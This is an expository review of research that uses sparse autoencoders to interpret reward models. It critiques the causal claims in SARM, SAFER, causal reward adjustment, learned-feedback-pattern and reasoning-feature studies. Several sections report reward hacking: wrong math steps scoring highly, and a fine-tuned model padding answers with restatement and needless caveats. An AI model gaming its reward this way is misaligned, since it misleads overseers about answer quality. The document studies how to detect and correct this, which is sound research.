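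Activations alone usually can't reveal how an intervention on them would change a network's output. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove that two networks can give identical outputs on all the available texts and still respond differently to an intervention, if it moves the activations in a direction along which they never vary across those texts. When Gemma 2 9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak", zeroing the feature that a standard selection method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while zeroing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Guo and colleagues use gradients to estimate such effects. For a linear reward head, the gradient is w on every input, so the effect of an edit to h is known exactly.

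### What the sum leaves open

Like direct logit attribution, the sum leaves out indirect effects. The reward model in the example may therefore still use accuracy, for instance if an earlier layer writes a weaker hedging signal when accuracy is high. Nadaf found, as Mukherjee and Sitaram did, that direct contributions predicted the effects of patching poorly.

The breakdown also depends on the dictionary. A second autoencoder might replace two of the features with a single feature for answers that are both accurate and long. If its direction were halfway between the original two, its w·d would be 0.5/√2, or about 0.35, and part of the same reward would be credited to a feature with "accurate" in its name.

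Steering close to the head can't establish what a direction represents either. Adding αv to h changes the reward by α(w·v), which gives a straight line whatever v represents. Nadaf added directions for six concepts to the activations of Skywork, an open reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, and took the resulting straight lines as a strong sign that the model represents the concepts linearly. But each line's slope is 2.8 to 2.9 times the cosine between the direction and w, which is roughly what the formula gives when the direction vectors have equal length. The directions for confidence and hedging also raised the reward by similar amounts (0.77 and 0.71 per unit), though the concepts are nearly opposite, so the two directions probably share something that neither name describes.

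### A reward built from named features

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces SARM, a model that computes the reward directly from the feature activations, r = Σ w_i f_i, with one learned weight per feature. SARM never reconstructs h, so the reward has no remainder.

To build the reward model, the researchers trained an autoencoder on middle-layer activations from each of two Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, using about a billion tokens of web text. They then discarded the layers above, froze the autoencoder's encoder, and trained the lower layers and the feature weights on 80,000 preference pairs. In the version built from the 8-billion-parameter model, at most 192 of 65,536 features are active on any response.

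SARM's design specifies how the last step uses each feature, so researchers don't have to discover it. Every active feature with a non-zero weight changes the reward by exactly w_i f_i. The design doesn't have to reduce accuracy, since the largest SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for Skywork and 72.3 for GPT-4.1. The two smaller versions scored 62.5 and 64.2, below every other model in the comparison.

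When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the score fell from 73.6 to 68.4. The random version also computes its reward as a weighted sum, so a weighted sum alone doesn't make a reward model interpretable. How well the sum explains a reward depends on how well its features are named.

GPT-4o named each feature from texts that activate it. The signs of the weights look sensible, with a positive weight for ethical considerations and a negative one for harmful advice. But the texts printed for "ethical considerations" include "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask", which suggests that the feature may respond to polite closing lines. The layers below the frozen encoder also kept changing as they learned to predict preferences, so they could have learned to activate a feature on text unlike the text that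 gave it its original meaning. Zhang and colleagues described the features after this training, which reduces the problem if the descriptions are right.

They also tested control by picking the feature most associated with safe responses and multiplying its weight by a constant. Rewards for the preferred responses to safety prompts rose, and the distribution of all other rewards barely moved. They conclude that the features are "causally controllable". This is true of the link from feature to reward, but the formula already guaranteed it. The test adds information about where the feature is active, but its comparison is too coarse. "All other rewards" combines rejected responses to safety prompts with responses about everything else. If the feature were equally active on unsafe answers to the same prompts, their rewards would rise too, and the larger group could hide the increase. Plotting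 the rejected safety responses separately would show whether the feature responds to safe answers or just to the topic of safety.

### Testing safety features by changing the training data

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, looked for safety features in an ordinary reward model. They trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 preference pairs concerned with safety, then fitted an autoencoder with 16,384 features three quarters of the way through the network. They scored each feature by

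s_i = (F_i⁺ − F_i⁻) / (F_i⁺ + F_i⁻ + C)

where F_i⁺ and F_i⁻ are its total activations on the preferred and the rejected responses. C is the average of F_i⁺ + F_i⁻ over all features, and it stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated how relevant the top-scoring features were to safety, and the researchers kept the 32 with the highest rating.

The top-ranked feature shows how uncertain such labels are. Its score of 0.59 means it is more active on the preferred, safer responses, yet GPT-4o described it as capturing content that engages in or promotes harm. Refusals often mention the harm that was requested, so the feature may respond to harm as a subject, whether the answer assists with it or not.

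To test the features, Shi and colleagues used them to find the pairs in which the preferred response looked much safer than the rejected one. They swapped the labels on these pairs and trained new reward models on the altered data. For comparison, they swapped labels at random or on pairs chosen by the difference in reward. The table gives RewardBench scores with 5 per cent of the labels swapped.

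| Pairs chosen by | 1B, safety | 1B, chat | 3B, safety | 3B, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None swapped | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| Chance | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| Difference in reward | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| Safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Swapping 0.5 per cent of the labels, about 500 pairs, lowered the smaller model's safety score to 83.1. The features also helped clean the data. Removing the 4 per cent of pairs with the lowest safety scores raised the two models' safety results to 94.2 and 96.5, while removing random pairs left them at 93.0 and 94.3.

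These experiments intervene only on the training data. They show that the chosen pairs have a large and specific influence on what a new reward model learns about safety. They don't show that the original reward model's decisions depend on the 32 features, though Shi and colleagues imply this by saying that it favours one response "due to" a strong activation. The retrained models start again from Llama and may not contain the same features. A text classifier trained to recognise refusals might also have found much the same pairs. A direct test would be to ablate the 32 features in the original model and check whether accuracy on safety falls while accuracy on chat holds.

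*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) identifies another gap, which SARM shares. Neither study examines whether the reward stays stable when someone rewords a response without changing its meaning.

### Adjusting for features linked to reward hacking

Some reward models score a solution step by step, and a search procedure keeps the partial solutions with the highest scores. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a step that required x to be both at least 5 and at most −5 scored 0.973. The paper uses the term "reward hacking" for cases where a wrong step gets a high score.

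Their explanation is that certain features of style (Z), such as stock phrases or the length of a step, affect both which steps solvers write (X) and how generously annotators scored the training examples (Y). A common cause of this kind is called a confounder. If all the confounders are known, a standard formula called backdoor adjustment removes their influence:

E[Y | do(X)] = Σ_z E[Y | X, Z = z] P(Z = z)

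In words, we score the same step under every possible value of the style features, then average the scores, weighting each by how common its value is.

To apply this, Song and colleagues trained autoencoders on every layer of two 7-billion-parameter reward models. They selected features whose average activation differed clearly between reward-hacking steps and all other steps (an absolute t-statistic above 4). For each new step, they replaced the selected activations with a range of typical values, ran the rest of the model for each value, and averaged the scores. If such a feature fed directly into a linear head, this would replace f_i(w·d_i) with the feature's average contribution. That average would be the same for every step, so the feature could no longer affect their ranking.

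Accuracy, averaged over the two reward models and three solvers, rose from 57.3 to 60.2 per cent on MATH and from 77.9 to 79.5 per cent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. The adjustment lowered the scores of reward-hacking steps by about 0.04 on average and had little effect on other steps. The same adjustment with random features changed almost nothing, though features matched for how often they are active would have been a stronger control.

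Of the three studies, this one comes closest to showing causal use, because it intervenes on the reward model's own activations and holds features steady instead of pushing them to extremes. The drop in scores therefore suggests that the features' ordinary variation had been raising the scores of some wrong steps.

The claim to recover the true reward is much less secure, because it assumes that the selected features are unrelated to correctness. The selection method can't test this assumption, because it compares wrong steps that scored highly with all other steps. It could therefore select a feature that detects errors, or one that responds to whatever earns good steps their high scores. Averaging such features out would discard useful information. The gains in accuracy suggest only that the adjustment removes more error than it adds.

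There are also reasons to doubt the labels and the features. The paper's appendix gives two further examples of reward hacking, but both solutions are correct. One asks for the value of a when the equation 8x³ + 4ax² + 2bx + a = 0 has three positive roots whose base-2 logarithms sum to 5. The product of the roots is then 32 and also −a/8, so a = −256. The solution gives this answer, but according to the commentary it is missing a minus sign. If the labels used to select the features contained similar mistakes, some features were selected for the wrong reason. And in the one layer for which Song and colleagues show the autoencoder's training, about 3,600 features were still active at a time, in a model whose activations have 4,096 entries. With so many active at once, few are likely to have a single clear meaning.

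### What training on feedback leaves in a model

In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2024), Marks, Abdullah and colleagues made an early attempt to find out what a model learns when developers train it on such rewards. They studied models with 70 million to 2 billion parameters. They call a pattern in a model's activations a "learned feedback pattern" if fine-tuning on feedback creates it and it improves the model's performance on the fine-tuning task.

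In one experiment, researchers trained three models to continue film reviews positively. The reward was the sum of the words' ratings in a lexicon where people had scored words from −4 to 4. The researchers then compared sentences such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". They measured the distance between the activations for the positive or negative word and those for the neutral word, and gave it a plus sign for positive words and a minus sign for negative ones. They then trained a probe to predict this signed distance from sparse-autoencoder features.

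The probe's predictions had the right sign for 76 to 92 per cent of words, but correlated only weakly with the size of the ratings. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, was 0.093 for the best model and 0.042 and 0.023 for the others. For models fine-tuned on preference pairs to be helpful or toxic, probes that only had to tell positive from negative examples were at least 99.8 per cent accurate. This accuracy may not come from the fine-tuning, because language models can distinguish toxic from harmless text without training on such feedback. The baseline for the lexicon correlations was a probe with random weights, but a probe on the same model before fine-tuning would have shown what the feedback added.

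Marks and colleagues checked the probes by having GPT-4 describe a sample of the features and mark those relevant to the fine-tuning task. On inputs for which the probe predicted strong positive feedback, the marked features were active 14 to 20 per cent of the time, compared with 4 to 9 per cent for the average feature. The two ways of picking out features therefore partly agree. This can't show that fine-tuning created the features, because the descriptions were based on film reviews and tended to mention films whatever the feature did. In one sample of 50 features, 21 had descriptions about opinions or reviews of films after fine-tuning, compared with 13 in the original model.

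The check also could not show that the model relies on the features. To test this, the researchers zeroed the marked features and measured the average reward of the model's continuations. The average reward fell from 2.07 to 1.96 in one model and from 1.95 to 1.69 in another, and stayed at 1.43 in the third. Even the larger drop is weak evidence without a matching ablation of random features.

Beigi and colleagues infer a reward from a trained model's behaviour by training a separate reward network to tell the model's responses after fine-tuning from its responses before. The network's rewards had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with the rewards used to fine-tune the model. They then calculate each feature's contribution to this network's reward, f_i(w·d_i), and flag the features that contribute unusually much on known examples of reward hacking. For a model that had learned to write at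 length, the flagged features included restatement and unnecessary caveats. In a test with a deliberately flawed reward, penalising the flagged contributions during further training cut the gap between that reward and a better reference reward from 1.86 to 0.41.

The contributions are exact for the reconstructed network, but that network is not the fine-tuned model. Beigi and colleagues also acknowledge that many different rewards could explain the same behaviour. Their result shows that the features are useful for correcting a model, but it does not show that the model represents them.

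### Good reasoning or a finished answer

Rewards can also serve as labels for finding features. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) took solutions written during reinforcement learning, which already had rewards. They labeled 1,000 high-reward solutions as good reasoning and 1,000 low-reward ones as bad reasoning, and trained an autoencoder on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B as it processed these solutions.

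To measure how well the features separated the two classes, they used the silhouette score. For each solution, let p be its average distance to the others in its own class and q its average distance to the other class. The score is the average of

(q − p) / max(p, q)

The score is near 0 when the classes overlap and near 1 when they form tight clusters that are far apart. With all 16,384 features, it was 0.005. It rose to 0.79 when Nagilla and colleagues kept only the features that individually separated the classes and projected them onto a two-dimensional map. Part of that rise is circular, because they chose those features for how well they separated these same solutions.

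Several control tests then showed that the separation had little to do with reasoning. The researchers first trained a classifier on word frequencies, with no access to activations. It reached an AUC of 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out solutions. The phrases most typical of good solutions included "boxed" and "final answer".

A second classifier used only three facts about each solution: its length, whether its reasoning section was closed, and whether it gave a final answer in a box. It reached 0.70, although the result varied widely between test splits. Of the good solutions, 99 per cent had a boxed answer, compared with 69 per cent of the bad ones. All the good solutions closed the reasoning section, compared with 83 per cent of the bad ones. The features that seemed to mark good reasoning could therefore be detecting that the solution was finished.

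The third control used an autoencoder that other researchers had trained on ordinary text from the same model. None of its features passed the selection rule, and even its 50 most different features gave a silhouette score of only 0.02. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that their own autoencoder had fitted the particular solutions it was trained on. They note that this control changes both the kind of text and the filtering by reward. An autoencoder trained on unfiltered solutions to the same sort of problem would separate the effects of these two changes.

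They attribute most of the separation to completeness, which is somewhat more than the controls establish. The presence of a boxed answer alone would give an AUC of only 0.65, and the word classifier still reached 0.83 after they removed digits and phrases connected with the answer. So other differences in wording must also help separate the classes, and these could reflect the topic, the difficulty of the problem or the reasoning itself.

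Other studies test for such cues by rewriting the text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) inserted tokens associated with reasoning into text that contained none, and paraphrased reasoning without changing its meaning. Many supposed reasoning features responded to the inserted tokens or stopped responding when the reasoning was paraphrased. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for autoencoders trained on whole chunks of text instead of single tokens. One of these still detected 66 per cent of passages in which a writer backtracks after the usual verbal cues were removed, while two token-level autoencoders detected under 5 per cent.

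The solutions that Nagilla and colleagues collected would allow a similar test without rewriting. About 690 of the low-reward solutions contain a boxed answer. Comparing these with finished high-reward solutions of similar length would hold completeness roughly constant. Any features that still separated the two groups would be better candidates for features of reasoning.
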